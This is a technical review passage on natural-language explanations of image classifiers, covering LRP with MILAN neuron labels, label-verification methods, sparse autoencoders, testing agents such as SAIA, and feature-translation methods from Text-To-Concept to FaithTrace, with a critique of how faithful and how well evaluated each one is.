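The ranking comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score of the predicted label and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each neuron $i$ in the layer before it gets a share in proportion to what it contributed to $j$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} m_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

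where $m_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight that connects it to $j$.

In an invented example, a network gives "lakeside" a logit of 6. Neuron A contributed 4 of this and neuron B contributed 2, so their relevances are 4 and 2. Neurons P and Q, one layer further back, feed both A and B. A's activation is 2, of which 1.5 came from P and 0.5 from Q. B's activation is 1, of which 0.2 came from P and 0.8 from Q. The relevance of P is then $(1.5/2)\times 4 + (0.2/1)\times 2 = 3.4$, and that of Q is $(0.5/2)\times 4 + (0.8/1)\times 2 = 2.6$, which again add up to 6.

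Just before the logits, LRP uses the same weight-times-activation sum as a concept bottleneck model. In earlier layers, it is more of a rule for dividing up the logit. Removing P wouldn't necessarily lower the logit by 3.4, because the network isn't linear. The rule also produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. If P contributed 5 to a neuron and Q contributed $-4.9$, their shares would be 50 and $-49$ times that neuron's relevance. Because LRP starts from the predicted label alone, a neuron that raises "lakeside" and "seashore" equally can rank high without helping to choose between them.

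Wojciechowski and colleagues chose LRP because it scores neurons, whereas many alternatives score pixels or image segments, and because it had done well in earlier tests of faithfulness. They kept the ten highest-scoring neurons.

### Naming a neuron

The labels come from MILAN, a system that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. MILAN collects the 15 images that excite a neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron responded. It then looks for a description $d$ that a person would give for this set of regions $E$ but wouldn't give for just any neuron. The score is

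$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. A captioning model estimates the first probability and a language model the second. Both learned from about 60,000 human descriptions of what excites some 20,000 neurons in seven networks.

One neuron in the MILAN paper responds to patches of grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "animals" has probability 0.010 given the regions and 0.02 in general, while "grass near animals" has probability 0.008 given the regions and 0.0001 in general. The captioning model alone would rank "animals" higher. MILAN's full scores are $-3.8$ for "animals" and $-3.0$ for "grass near animals", so it selects the more specific label.

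Unlike the annotators who justified a "western grebe" label, these annotators described whatever the image regions that most strongly activated a neuron had in common. They could therefore write "water" if the regions showed water.

MILAN's labels can be wrong, incomplete or vague. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, omitted cupcakes from its label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and sometimes produced phrases like "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues describe their comparison with human labels as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

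### From neurons to a sentence about a lake

The method records where each neuron responded by laying a 3-by-3 grid over the neuron's activation map and listing the cells where the activation exceeds half its maximum. It shortens the list by calling the top two rows "upper half" and the bottom two "lower half", so the middle row belongs to both. If more than six cells are active, it records the position as "entire image".

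The language model GPT-4 receives the predicted class and the ten labels with their positions. For a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "lakeside", GPT-4 wrote that the classifier had detected water in the lower half and the bottom-right corner, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom, and "items with straight features" at the left and bottom. The photograph need not contain a volcano, because the volcano label describes the images that excite the neuron most, and the mountains behind the water may have been enough to excite it here. A reader can't tell this from the finished text alone.

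The prompt also instructs GPT-4 to leave out labels that don't fit the predicted class, such as "animal heads" for "dentist", and never to mention the omission. The prompt's sample record is for another lakeside image and includes the labels "animal heads" and "dogs and guinea pig". The sample answer mentions nature, the ocean, grass and the colour green, but no animals.

This makes the text more readable and probably removes some bad neuron labels, but it can also remove the reasons a user most needs to see. If a classifier had learned to recognise dentists by a poster of a horse in the waiting room, the neuron for animal heads might rank highest under LRP but be left out of the explanation. The method discards reasons that would surprise a reader, which makes its explanations more plausible but less faithful to the classifier.

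Sometimes GPT-4 keeps an odd label and justifies it with a comment that didn't come from the classifier. Its explanation for "volcano" mentions a gusher of water, "which could be interpreted as lava". Its explanation for "coral reef" repeats MILAN's vague label, "similar color patterns", and adds that these are common in coral reefs.

Annotators compared the records with the finished texts and found unsupported content in 8% of texts and important omissions in 44%. Wojciechowski and colleagues expected omissions because the prompt was for a summary. The annotators accepted 58% of the texts. When the open model Llama 3 70B wrote the texts, the share with unsupported content rose to 46%, but the acceptance rate was still 58%, so acceptance is evidently a poor guide to whether a text matches its record.

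### Results on a ResNet-18

The intervention tests used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier. Annotators either covered the parts of the image mentioned in an explanation or picked up to five neurons from a labelled list for the researchers to switch off.

| Explanations | Label changed, regions covered | Average drop in probability | Label changed, neurons masked | Average drop in probability |
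|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron pipeline | 88% | 0.46 | 66% | 0.34 |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.07 |
| Captions | 50% | 0.26 | 20% | 0.06 |

The pipeline's lead is largest in the neuron test. With its explanations, masking each additional neuron lowered the probability a little more, whereas almost all of the effect came from the first neuron with the other two.

The neuron test is also the least fair comparison, because the readers' list and the pipeline's explanations use the same MILAN labels. The result still suggests that LRP had picked neurons that matter. The paper lacks a more direct control, which would mask LRP's top five neurons and then five random ones, without involving readers. The pipeline's longer texts and the classifier's low accuracy also weaken the results of both tests.

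The competing methods were weak baselines because neither was explaining the ResNet's label. For an image that the ResNet labelled "cradle", NLX-GPT described a bathroom with a sink and a toilet, and the captioning model described a guitar case. No reader could identify the neurons behind "cradle" from either description. A generator that receives the predicted label, as the 2016 bird model did, would have been a stronger baseline.

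Wojciechowski and colleagues also checked whether the explanations change with the image. After they covered parts of a picture, 78% of the neurons in the record were different on average. Even light random noise changed the text considerably. The new explanation's BLEU overlap with the original was 41, compared with 26 for explanations of different images. Some change is appropriate because noise alters the activations, but users could get noticeably different reasons for two photographs that look the same.

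### The earlier FLEX method

FLEX, a system Wickramanayake and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an important advance on the 2016 model. It identifies the features responsible for a bird classifier's decision, associates them with words, and uses them to generate the explanatory sentence.

FLEX learns its words from human descriptions of birds, so its sentences sound natural but its vocabulary is narrow. Those descriptions rarely mention the background, so FLEX has few suitable words for a decisive feature that responds to water. The neuron pipeline can name the water, but its labels are cruder, and one like "items with straight features" is too vague to be of much use to a birdwatcher.

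### How accurate are the neuron labels?

Even a perfect ranking of neurons produces a false explanation if their labels are wrong. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) tests a label by giving it to an image generator and running the generated pictures through the network. Its main score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. In a first test on the ResNet-18's output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names, correct labels scored 0.98 and random ones 0.47.

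For neurons in the layer before the output, MILAN's labels scored 0.61 on a ResNet-18 and 0.44 on the larger ResNet-50. Kopf and colleagues note that labels such as "white areas" are hard to draw, which probably accounts for part of the low score. But the pipeline also uses MILAN on a ResNet-18, so many of the phrases in its explanations may be little better than random. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead uses CLIP to match neurons with concepts. Its labels scored 0.93 on the ResNet-18, so replacing MILAN with this method would be an obvious improvement.

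Newer methods test labels while choosing them. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label for a neuron, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the label's score. The language model uses the scores to propose another label, and the process runs for ten rounds. One neuron was first labelled "pool table" but responded more strongly to "weightlifting". LINE's labels reached an AUC of 0.97 on a ResNet-18, compared with 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect in the same study.

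SIEVE, introduced in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), groups the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, so that one neuron can have several labels. It then generates pictures from each label and discards the label if they don't activate the neuron. For one neuron, only 26% of the pictures generated from "small round beards" activated it, compared with 98% for "curly dense coat". On a ResNet-50, the average rate was 86% for SIEVE's labels, 58% for CLIP-Dissect's and 46% for MILAN's.

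These scores favour the new methods, because both choose labels using much the same kind of test that is then used to evaluate them. On output neurons, where the right answer is known, Ji and colleagues found SIEVE's labels about as close to the class names as CLIP-Dissect's. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well a label predicts a neuron's activation on ordinary photographs, using another image-text model to score how well each photograph fits the label. The correlation for LINE on the ResNet-18 was only 0.057, the best of the four methods they compared. The scoring model adds some noise, but clearly a label can name something that strongly activates a neuron and still be a poor guide to how the neuron behaves on most images.

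### What the top images miss

This happens because most labels come from the few images that excite a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that human evaluations usually show raters only these images. Raters judge whether the label fits them, but not whether it fits images that excite the neuron less, or whether other images that match the label excite the neuron at all. For example, raters would accept the label "animal" for a neuron that responds only to Dalmatians.

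Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between label and activation across the whole dataset. Having people check every image would have cost about \$108,000, so they chose the most informative images and corrected for raters' errors, which cut the cost to \$720. The best labels for vision neurons were weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". These beat labels written by language models, including those from MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on neurons. But a weighted sum is hard to put into a sentence that a lay reader would understand.

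Weak responses matter for explanations because the photograph to be explained is rarely among a neuron's top 15 images. Suppose one neuron in the husky classifier responds strongly to white fur and less strongly to snow. Its top images all show white dogs, so MILAN labels it "white dogs". On a new photograph of a grey husky, the neuron responds to the snow, and LRP correctly ranks it first. The explanation gives "white dogs in the lower half" as the reason. Masking the neuron changes the prediction, so the explanation passes that test too. The only clue to the mistake is the position, since the snow is in the lower half.

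### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. A common theory, superposition, is that a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It is a small extra network that turns the classifier's feature vector $z$ into a list of feature activations $s$, usually longer than $z$ and mostly zeros, and then rebuilds $z$ from that list:

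$$s=\sigma\big(W(z-b)\big),\qquad z\approx b+\sum_k s_k\,d_k.$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and $d_k$ is feature $k$'s direction in the vector space. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector while keeping few features active, for example by allowing only the 32 largest. Ideally, one feature will then stand for snow and another for white fur.

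If the classifier has a linear head with weights $w_c$ for label $c$, feature $k$ adds $s_k\,(w_c\cdot d_k)$ to that label's logit, so a program could build an explanation by ranking the features by that amount. Any error in the rebuilt vector would remain unexplained. The features would also need names, and a feature may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked features against the human-annotated attributes of the bird photographs. They matched each attribute with up to three features that tend to be active when it is present. Then they used an image editor to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off with the change. This is a much better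 test than a correlation, because a feature that is only correlated with spotted breasts shouldn't respond to the edit.

A simple classifier trained on the same vectors recognised the attributes far better than the features did, so the vectors contained much information about the attributes that individual features didn't capture. With one common type of autoencoder, adding features improved the match with the bird annotations but made responses to the edits much less reliable. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size.

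*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tested how well written labels predict a feature's activations. A language model wrote a label for each feature based on captions of small image patches and the feature's activation in each patch, then used the label to predict the feature's activations in other images. Across 27 combinations of dataset, vision model and autoencoder, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some individual features scored much higher, including one labelled "water" at 0.88. The paper cautions that captions lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captions rather than the feature. Still, an explanation could combine a well-supported label such as "water" with another that is close to a guess. Including each label's score or leaving out the weak labels would be more honest.

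### Agents that test their own explanations

An agent can avoid neuron labels by experimenting on the classifier's output. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built such an agent, SAIA, in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. SAIA proposes a cue that the classifier may rely on, generates and edits images to test the idea, and writes a conclusion. It then checks the conclusion on new images, some with the cue and some without. If the classifier's scores don't differ as expected, SAIA starts again.

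The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted cues, which they made by lowering an object detector's score whenever a chosen attribute was missing. When the cue was strong, a language model judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than those of three simpler methods in about 60% of comparisons, a modest lead. SAIA also found cues that nobody had planted, such as CLIP's reliance on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

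SAIA describes what a model tends to rely on, not why it gave a particular photograph its label. It also has trouble when a model accepts either of two attributes. Li and colleagues built five models that needed two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both in 80% of cases. For five models in which either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first. A similar agent without the final check never found both in either group. If a grebe classifier accepted either a red eye or water, SAIA might well report the eye and miss the water.

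## Can a classifier's features be translated into words without explanation data?

Labels for single neurons miss whatever a classifier encodes across many neurons. Another approach translates the whole feature vector by linking the classifier's feature space to a space that already contains text embeddings. Four methods published between 2023 and 2026 do this for trained classifiers without needing example explanations. Each later method tries to fix a fault in an earlier one.

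### A linear map into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that one can predict the features of one vision model from those of another surprisingly well with a linear map, even when the models differ in design and training. To connect a classifier to CLIP, their method, Text-To-Concept, runs the same photographs through both models. It then fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that turn the classifier's feature vector $z=f(x)$ into a prediction of CLIP's image vector $E_{\text{img}}(x)$:

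$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\|Wz+b-E_{\text{img}}(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Ordinary linear regression on $N$ photographs, without labels or captions, fits the map $h(z)=Wz+b$ from the classifier's features $z$ to CLIP's space. In the reported tests, about a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs was enough. Because $h(z)$ lies in CLIP's space, its cosine similarity to any phrase is easy to compute, and the phrases with the highest similarity become the explanation.

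Moayeri and colleagues tested the translation by using it to classify images into new categories. Some transformers trained without labels sorted photographs into 17 broad groups with 85% accuracy. On handwritten digits, most models did little better than guessing. Both results make sense if the translation reflects what the features encode, because telling a 3 from an 8 is of little use on ImageNet.

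They argue that such a simple map changes the content of the features very little. It can't build complicated new features, but it can multiply one direction by ten and another by zero. The regression sets those factors to match CLIP, so a feature that strongly affects the classifier's logit may be scaled to almost zero.

The larger fault is that the ranking does not use the classifier's head. For a cat on a sofa, Text-To-Concept's explanation was "cushions", and for a photograph labelled "person" it was "sedan shape". Two classifiers with the same encoder but different heads would get the same ranking of phrases. The 2016 captioning model had the same problem.

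In one experiment, Moayeri and colleagues translated the head by mapping each label's weight vector into CLIP's space and having a language model turn it into a single word. Crowd workers judged the word relevant to photographs of the class for 92% to 95% of classes, depending on the classifier. This test is easy to pass, since "dog" would presumably count as relevant to any breed. The word also describes a class rather than one prediction. But the result suggests that the head's weights have a meaning that words can capture.

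### From class names to class weights

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, used those weights as a small dictionary. An ImageNet classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ for each of its 1,000 labels, and every label has a name, which gives 1,000 pairs of a text and a vector. They put each name into a phrase $t_c$, such as "an image of a goldfish", and encoded it with a text encoder that had never trained on images. A small network $m$ then learned to predict the weight vector from the encoded phrase, using the loss

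$$L=\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(m(t_c),\,w_c\big)\Big).$$

Training takes about ten seconds. Afterwards the network can turn any text, such as "bright red glow", into a vector, as if the text were the name of a 1,001st label. The similarity between that vector and $z$ measures how well the photograph would fit a label with that name.

They give a good reason for translating in this direction. A classifier's output depends on its weights as well as its features, so replacing those weights with a newly aligned text encoder produces a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

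A thousand examples is very little training data. To check whether the network could handle new text, Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 class names and used its predicted weights to recognise photographs of the other 100 classes. For a ResNet-50 choosing among all 1,000 labels, accuracy was 33.3%. It was 5.9% without two techniques that randomly or selectively weaken parts of the vectors during training. For one large vision transformer (ViT), the full method reached only 2.2% among all 1,000 labels, but 46.6% when the choice was restricted to the 100 new classes. They note that low figures are normal for this kind of problem. Explanations are even harder for the network, because a phrase like "bright red glow" does not name an object and resembles nothing in its training data.

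The method steers GPT-2, whose weights stay fixed, by adjusting a few extra input vectors called a prefix. At each word, it maps the unfinished sentence with each of 512 possible continuations into the classifier's space and compares the results with $z$. It then adjusts the prefix to make the better-fitting continuations more likely, and GPT-2 picks the next word. The system writes 20 sentences this way, adjusting the prefix throughout, and keeps the one with the highest CLIPScore. One explanation takes about 35 seconds on a single graphics card.

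Some of the explanations would help someone debug a classifier. When a ResNet-50 labelled a leatherback turtle "volcano", the explanation included lava flows and "a bright red glow", which suggests that the colour of the light caused the error. Others are plainly wrong, such as a sentence about caffeine and garlic powder for a photograph of a pill bottle with jars in the background.

In a related experiment that ranks short phrases, the top phrase for a tench, a freshwater fish, was "10 legs" when the classifier was a transformer called BEiT. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that BEiT, which cuts images into patches, mistook pieces of the fins for legs, but they didn't test this by covering the fins. A bad translation of BEiT's features into words is at least as likely, since the predicted weights for this classifier recognised new classes only 10.8% of the time.

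The method also compares text with the whole of $z$ and doesn't use the predicted label's weights when it writes the sentence. The sentence can therefore describe something in the photograph that had no effect on the label, even though learning from the head brings the translation closer to how the classifier uses its features.

### The same CLIPScore for every classifier

Sammani and Deligiannis compared their sentences with those of four supervised generators, versions of NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX trained on the ImageNetX texts. The table gives the results for plain NLX-GPT and five of the nine classifiers they reported. To measure feature similarity, they used an image generator to make a picture from each explanation and compared the classifier's features for that picture with its features for the photograph.

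| Classifier | CLIPScore, NLX-GPT | CLIPScore, zero-shot method | Feature similarity, NLX-GPT | Feature similarity, zero-shot method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.53 | 30.56 | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.53 | 30.56 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.53 | 30.92 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| DINOv2-B | 28.53 | 30.15 | 0.362 | 0.314 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 28.53 | 30.04 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

NLX-GPT scores 28.53 in every row because it isn't connected to any of these classifiers. It explains a label it chooses itself, so its sentences evidently stayed the same when the classifier changed. The other three supervised generators also each have a single CLIPScore for all nine classifiers. Their sentences can't be faithful explanations of nine different networks, and beating them on CLIPScore only shows that the zero-shot sentences fit the photographs better. The zero-shot scores do vary with the classifier,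 as they should, although the random starting values of the prefix could also cause some variation.

Even the zero-shot method's lead on CLIPScore is partly an effect of selection. Each zero-shot sentence is the one with the highest CLIPScore among 20 candidates, while the supervised sentence it is compared with had no such selection. Sammani and Deligiannis explain that similarity to $z$ had already guided the writing, so they wanted a different measure for the final choice. That would be sensible if they had then evaluated the sentences with a metric other than CLIPScore.

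Selecting a sentence by CLIPScore can also make the explanation less faithful. If one of the 20 sentences mentions the snow that led the classifier to predict "husky" and another describes the dog more fully, the second may well score higher.

Feature similarity is the only one of their scores that involves the classifier. By this measure, the method is about level with NLX-GPT for five of the six convolutional networks and behind it for the sixth, ConvNeXtV2-B, and for the three transformers. The gap is widest for ConvNeXtV2-B, at 0.364 against NLX-GPT's 0.458. They call the measure suboptimal because cosine similarity ignores vector length, but their own method uses cosine similarity both to train its network and to steer GPT-2.

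They also used LPIPS, which compares the photograph with the generated picture without using the classifier. Lower scores are better. NLX-GPT's scores on one version of LPIPS ranged from 0.717 to 0.723 across the nine classifiers, presumably because the image generator produced a slightly different picture each time. The zero-shot method's lead was between 0.004 and 0.015, so in some rows it is no larger than that variation.

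### Translating only the influential neurons

A translation of the whole feature vector tends to describe whatever is most prominent in the photograph. TEXTER, the method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, therefore finds the neurons that contributed most to the label and translates only what they respond to.

It finds them with integrated gradients. Let $F_c$ be the function that turns a feature vector into the logit for label $c$, and let $z'$ be a reference vector, here all zeros. The score of neuron $j$ is

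$$s_j=(z_j-z'_j)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c\big(z'+\frac{m}{M}(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_j}.$$

The calculation moves from the reference to the actual features in $M=100$ equal steps, averages the slope of the logit along the way, and multiplies it by the change in the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit for each unit of activation up to 1, and nothing after that. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient at that point would make the neuron look irrelevant. But half of the steps from 0 to 2 have a slope of 1, so the average is 0.5, and $0.5\times2=1$ is what the neuron added. When the head is a single layer, the slope is the same everywhere, and the score is the neuron's weight times its activation.

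TEXTER takes the six highest-scoring neurons and synthesises an image, called a concept image, that activates them as strongly as possible. An optimiser adjusts the image in 512 steps while keeping its overall mix of coarse and fine patterns similar to that of natural photographs, since unrestricted optimisation tends to produce images that don't resemble photographs. TEXTER then passes crops of the concept image through the classifier's encoder and Text-To-Concept's linear map, and picks the phrases nearest to the result. For the cat on the sofa, the explanation changed from "cushions" to "whisker spots".

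The neurons depend on the label, so TEXTER can also explain a label that the classifier rejected. When a classifier labelled a water snake "stick insect", TEXTER gave "slender antennae" as a reason for the wrong label and "slithering through vegetation" for the right one. The researchers think the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs.

To check that the concept images preserved what mattered, the researchers ran them through the classifier again. A ResNet-18 gave 92% of them the same label as the original photograph, but a ViT did so for only 11%. Features in transformers are more mixed together, so six raw neurons apparently don't isolate much. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which separates mixed features, raised the ViT's share to 99% but lowered the share from 79% to 48% for a ResNet-50 trained with a method called DINO.

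A high score on this check is weaker evidence than it seems, because an image designed to excite neurons that raise the "cat" logit should be labeled "cat" even if the photograph excited those neurons in some other way. The ResNet-18 was on average 1.38 times as confident about the concept images as about the photographs.

A concept image shows what activates the neurons most, which may not be in the photograph. For a photograph of a bullfrog with no clearly visible water, TEXTER's explanation was "croaking near water". The researchers conceded in their next paper that the synthesised images may contain elements with no direct role in the decision. The final choice of words also still depends on similarity in CLIP's embedding space.

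### Measuring a phrase's effect on the logit

The same team's next method, FaithTrace, keeps Text-To-Concept's linear map but uses similarity only to find a direction. For each phrase, Yamauchi and colleagues find the direction in which the classifier's features would fit the phrase better, then measure how fast the predicted label's logit rises in that direction.

Write $u=Wz+b$ for the translated features, $\hat{u}=u/\|u\|$ for the same vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat{t}$ for the phrase's CLIP vector, also of length 1. Their cosine similarity is

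$$s=\hat{u}\cdot\hat{t}=\frac{u\cdot\hat{t}}{\|u\|}.$$

The quotient rule gives the direction in which a change to $u$ raises the similarity fastest:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}=\frac{\hat{t}}{\|u\|}-\frac{u\cdot\hat{t}}{\|u\|^2}\,\hat{u}=\frac{\hat{t}-s\,\hat{u}}{\|u\|}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of $\hat{t}$ that lies along $u$, because moving that way would only make $u$ longer without turning it towards the phrase. Since $u=Wz+b$, the chain rule carries the direction back into the classifier's own feature space:

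$$v_t=\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}=W^{\top}\,\frac{\hat{t}-s\,\hat{u}}{\|u\|}.$$

Only the direction of $v_t$ matters, so FaithTrace scales it to length 1 and calls the result $\hat{v}_t$. For a small step $\epsilon$ along it, the logit becomes

$$g_c(z+\epsilon\hat{v}_t)\approx g_c(z)+\epsilon\,\nabla g_c(z)\cdot\hat{v}_t .$$

The quantity $\nabla g_c(z)\cdot\hat{v}_t$ is the directional derivative of the logit, which Yamauchi and colleagues call the directional score. FaithTrace outputs the phrases with the largest positive scores.

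An invented example with two features shows how this differs from similarity. The first measures snow, the second measures pointed ears, and the linear map leaves both unchanged. A photograph of a husky has $z=(3,4)$, so $\hat{u}=(0.6,0.8)$. The phrase "snow on the ground" has the vector $(1,0)$ and "pointed ears" has $(0,1)$. Their similarities to the photograph are 0.6 and 0.8, so Text-To-Concept would choose "pointed ears".

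The classifier's weights for "husky" are $(2,\,0.5)$, so it relies mostly on snow. For the snow phrase, the direction is $(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.64,-0.48)$, which becomes $(0.8,-0.6)$ when scaled to length 1. The directional score is $2\times0.8-0.5\times0.6=1.3$, so a step of 0.1 in this direction raises the logit from 8 to 8.13. For the ears phrase, the direction is $(-0.8,0.6)$ and the score is $-1.3$. FaithTrace therefore correctly chooses the snow phrase. The two scores are exact opposites only because a vector in two dimensions can turn only clockwise or anticlockwise. Real feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the scores of different phrases can vary independently.

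The ears helped the prediction in this example, adding $0.5\times4=2$ to the logit of 8. Their score is negative because turning towards the ears also turns away from the snow, which matters more. A negative directional score therefore doesn't prove that the named feature lowered the label's logit.

### How FaithTrace scored

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Every method chose from the same concept bank, which held 130 phrases for each prediction. The table shows how often a method's top phrase had a negative directional score, meaning that moving towards the phrase lowered the logit of the predicted label.

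| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.830 | 0.438 | 0.309 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.390 | 0.254 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 0.767 | 0.354 | 0.299 | 0.023 |
| ViT | 0.621 | 0.421 | 0.274 | 0.007 |
| ViT-S/8, DINO | 0.787 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.042 |

The drop from 0.309 to 0.037 on the ResNet-18 is less impressive than it looks because FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest directional score, so no method that uses the same bank could do better on this measure. Its top phrase can have a negative score only when all 130 phrases do, so 0.037 is the share of photographs for which the bank contained no phrase that raised the logit. Yamauchi and colleagues similarly attribute the remaining failures to the finite bank.

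The results for the two older methods are more informative, because neither was designed to maximise this score. Both did much better than random selection. TEXTER beat Text-To-Concept on four of the five classifiers, which supports its approach of isolating the influential neurons, but it did worse on the fifth.

Their second measure, the influence curve, moves the features by a larger amount, from 1% to 32% of the length of $z$. It also replaces the raw logit with a confidence based on the lead over the strongest rival label:

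$$q_c(z)=\sigma\Big(g_c(z)-\max_{j\neq c}g_j(z)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a step of size $\alpha$, the insertion score is the rise in confidence when the features move towards the phrase, and the deletion score is the fall when they move away from it:

$$q_c(z+\alpha\hat{v}_t)-q_c(z)\quad\text{and}\quad q_c(z)-q_c(z-\alpha\hat{v}_t).$$

Comparing the label with its rivals is an improvement because a phrase like "thick grey coat" may raise the logits of "husky" and "malamute" equally. The phrase then gets a high directional score even though it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one over the other. FaithTrace could also use the gap between the label's logit and its rival's to choose its phrases.

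On the ResNet-18, the insertion scores for the top three phrases, summed over all steps, were 0.087 for FaithTrace and 0.016 for TEXTER. The deletion scores were 0.193 and 0.093. These scores are only partly independent evidence, because the tests move the features along the same direction $\hat{v}_t$ that FaithTrace used to choose the phrase. Random phrases had a deletion score of 0.046 and an insertion score slightly below zero, so at these step sizes confidence fell on average whichever way the features moved. A method's scores are therefore evidence for it only to the extent that they exceed the random scores.

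Yamauchi and colleagues object that masking tests can't separate overlapping cues, which is a fair reason to want a measure inside the feature space. But many of the cues that FaithTrace names, such as an aquarium or a wetland, are easy to remove from a photograph, and editing them out would provide evidence that doesn't depend on $\hat{v}_t$.

### High scores for things that aren't in the photograph

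When the head is a single layer, its gradient is the label's weight vector, which is the same for every photograph. The photograph then affects FaithTrace's ranking only through the direction $\hat{v}_t$ and the list of candidate phrases, so a phrase can score well without naming anything visible.

Suppose the husky from the two-feature example stands on grass, so that $z=(0,4)$, and the classifier still outputs "husky". The similarity of "snow on the ground" is 0, and its direction is $(1,0)$. Its directional score is 2, higher than the 1.3 it had when there was snow. FaithTrace would explain the label by snow, even though the photograph has none. A third feature for sleds, with a weight of 3 and an activation of 0, would score 3 on both photographs and be chosen as the explanation for both.

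The score measures how much the logit would rise if a concept were more present, but a concept is a reason for a prediction only if it has already raised the logit. A concept bottleneck model handles this by multiplying each concept's weight by how strongly the concept is present. With those numbers, the snow contributes $2\times3=6$ on the first photograph and nothing on the second. FaithTrace already computes each phrase's similarity to the photograph, so requiring a minimum similarity would be an easy partial fix.

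The formula may also explain why the table shows between 62% and 86% of randomly chosen phrases pushing against the predicted label, even though every phrase in the bank is meant to suit it. The subtracted term $s\,\hat{u}$ grows with a phrase's similarity to the photograph. If moving further along $\hat{u}$ would raise the logit, as one would expect for the predicted label, subtracting this term lowers the phrase's score. Phrases that fit the photograph well would then need a stronger effect of their own to score positive.

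In practice, the bank offers some protection. A vision-language model writes 30 of the 130 phrases from the photograph. GPT-3.5 writes the other 100 from the label alone and can include features that no photograph shows. The two older methods explained a bee eater by its "distinctive chirping sound", while FaithTrace selected "iridescent green plumage". Yamauchi and colleagues report that FaithTrace tends to select cues visible in the photograph, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

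### What the wetland example shows

The most promising use of FaithTrace is finding spurious cues. When a classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron", Text-To-Concept gave the explanation "bird in motion", which would suit almost any photograph of a bird, while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, and Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the error. FaithTrace also explained a "goldfish" label by the "glass aquarium" behind the fish.

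A generator trained on the bird descriptions would almost never mention a wetland. FaithTrace found a suspicious cue that nobody had planted, and gave the user something specific to check. But the researchers didn't test whether replacing the background changed the label. Since the score depends heavily on the label's weights, "wetland habitat" might also rank high for a heron photographed in a car park. The phrase is therefore better evidence of what the classifier has learned about herons in general than of why it mislabelled this jay.

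The linear map can also make FaithTrace cite something the classifier doesn't use. For example, a classifier might recognise herons only by their blue plumage after training on photographs in which every heron stands in a wetland. CLIP's vectors for these photographs reflect the wetland. The regression has to predict those vectors from the classifier's features, and plumage is the best predictor available. The direction for "wetland habitat" therefore becomes the plumage direction. The heron logit rises along it, so FaithTrace wrongly attributes the label to the background. This explanation is believable because the herons in the training photographs do stand in wetlands. Conversely, a classifier that uses only the water might get the explanation "blue plumage".

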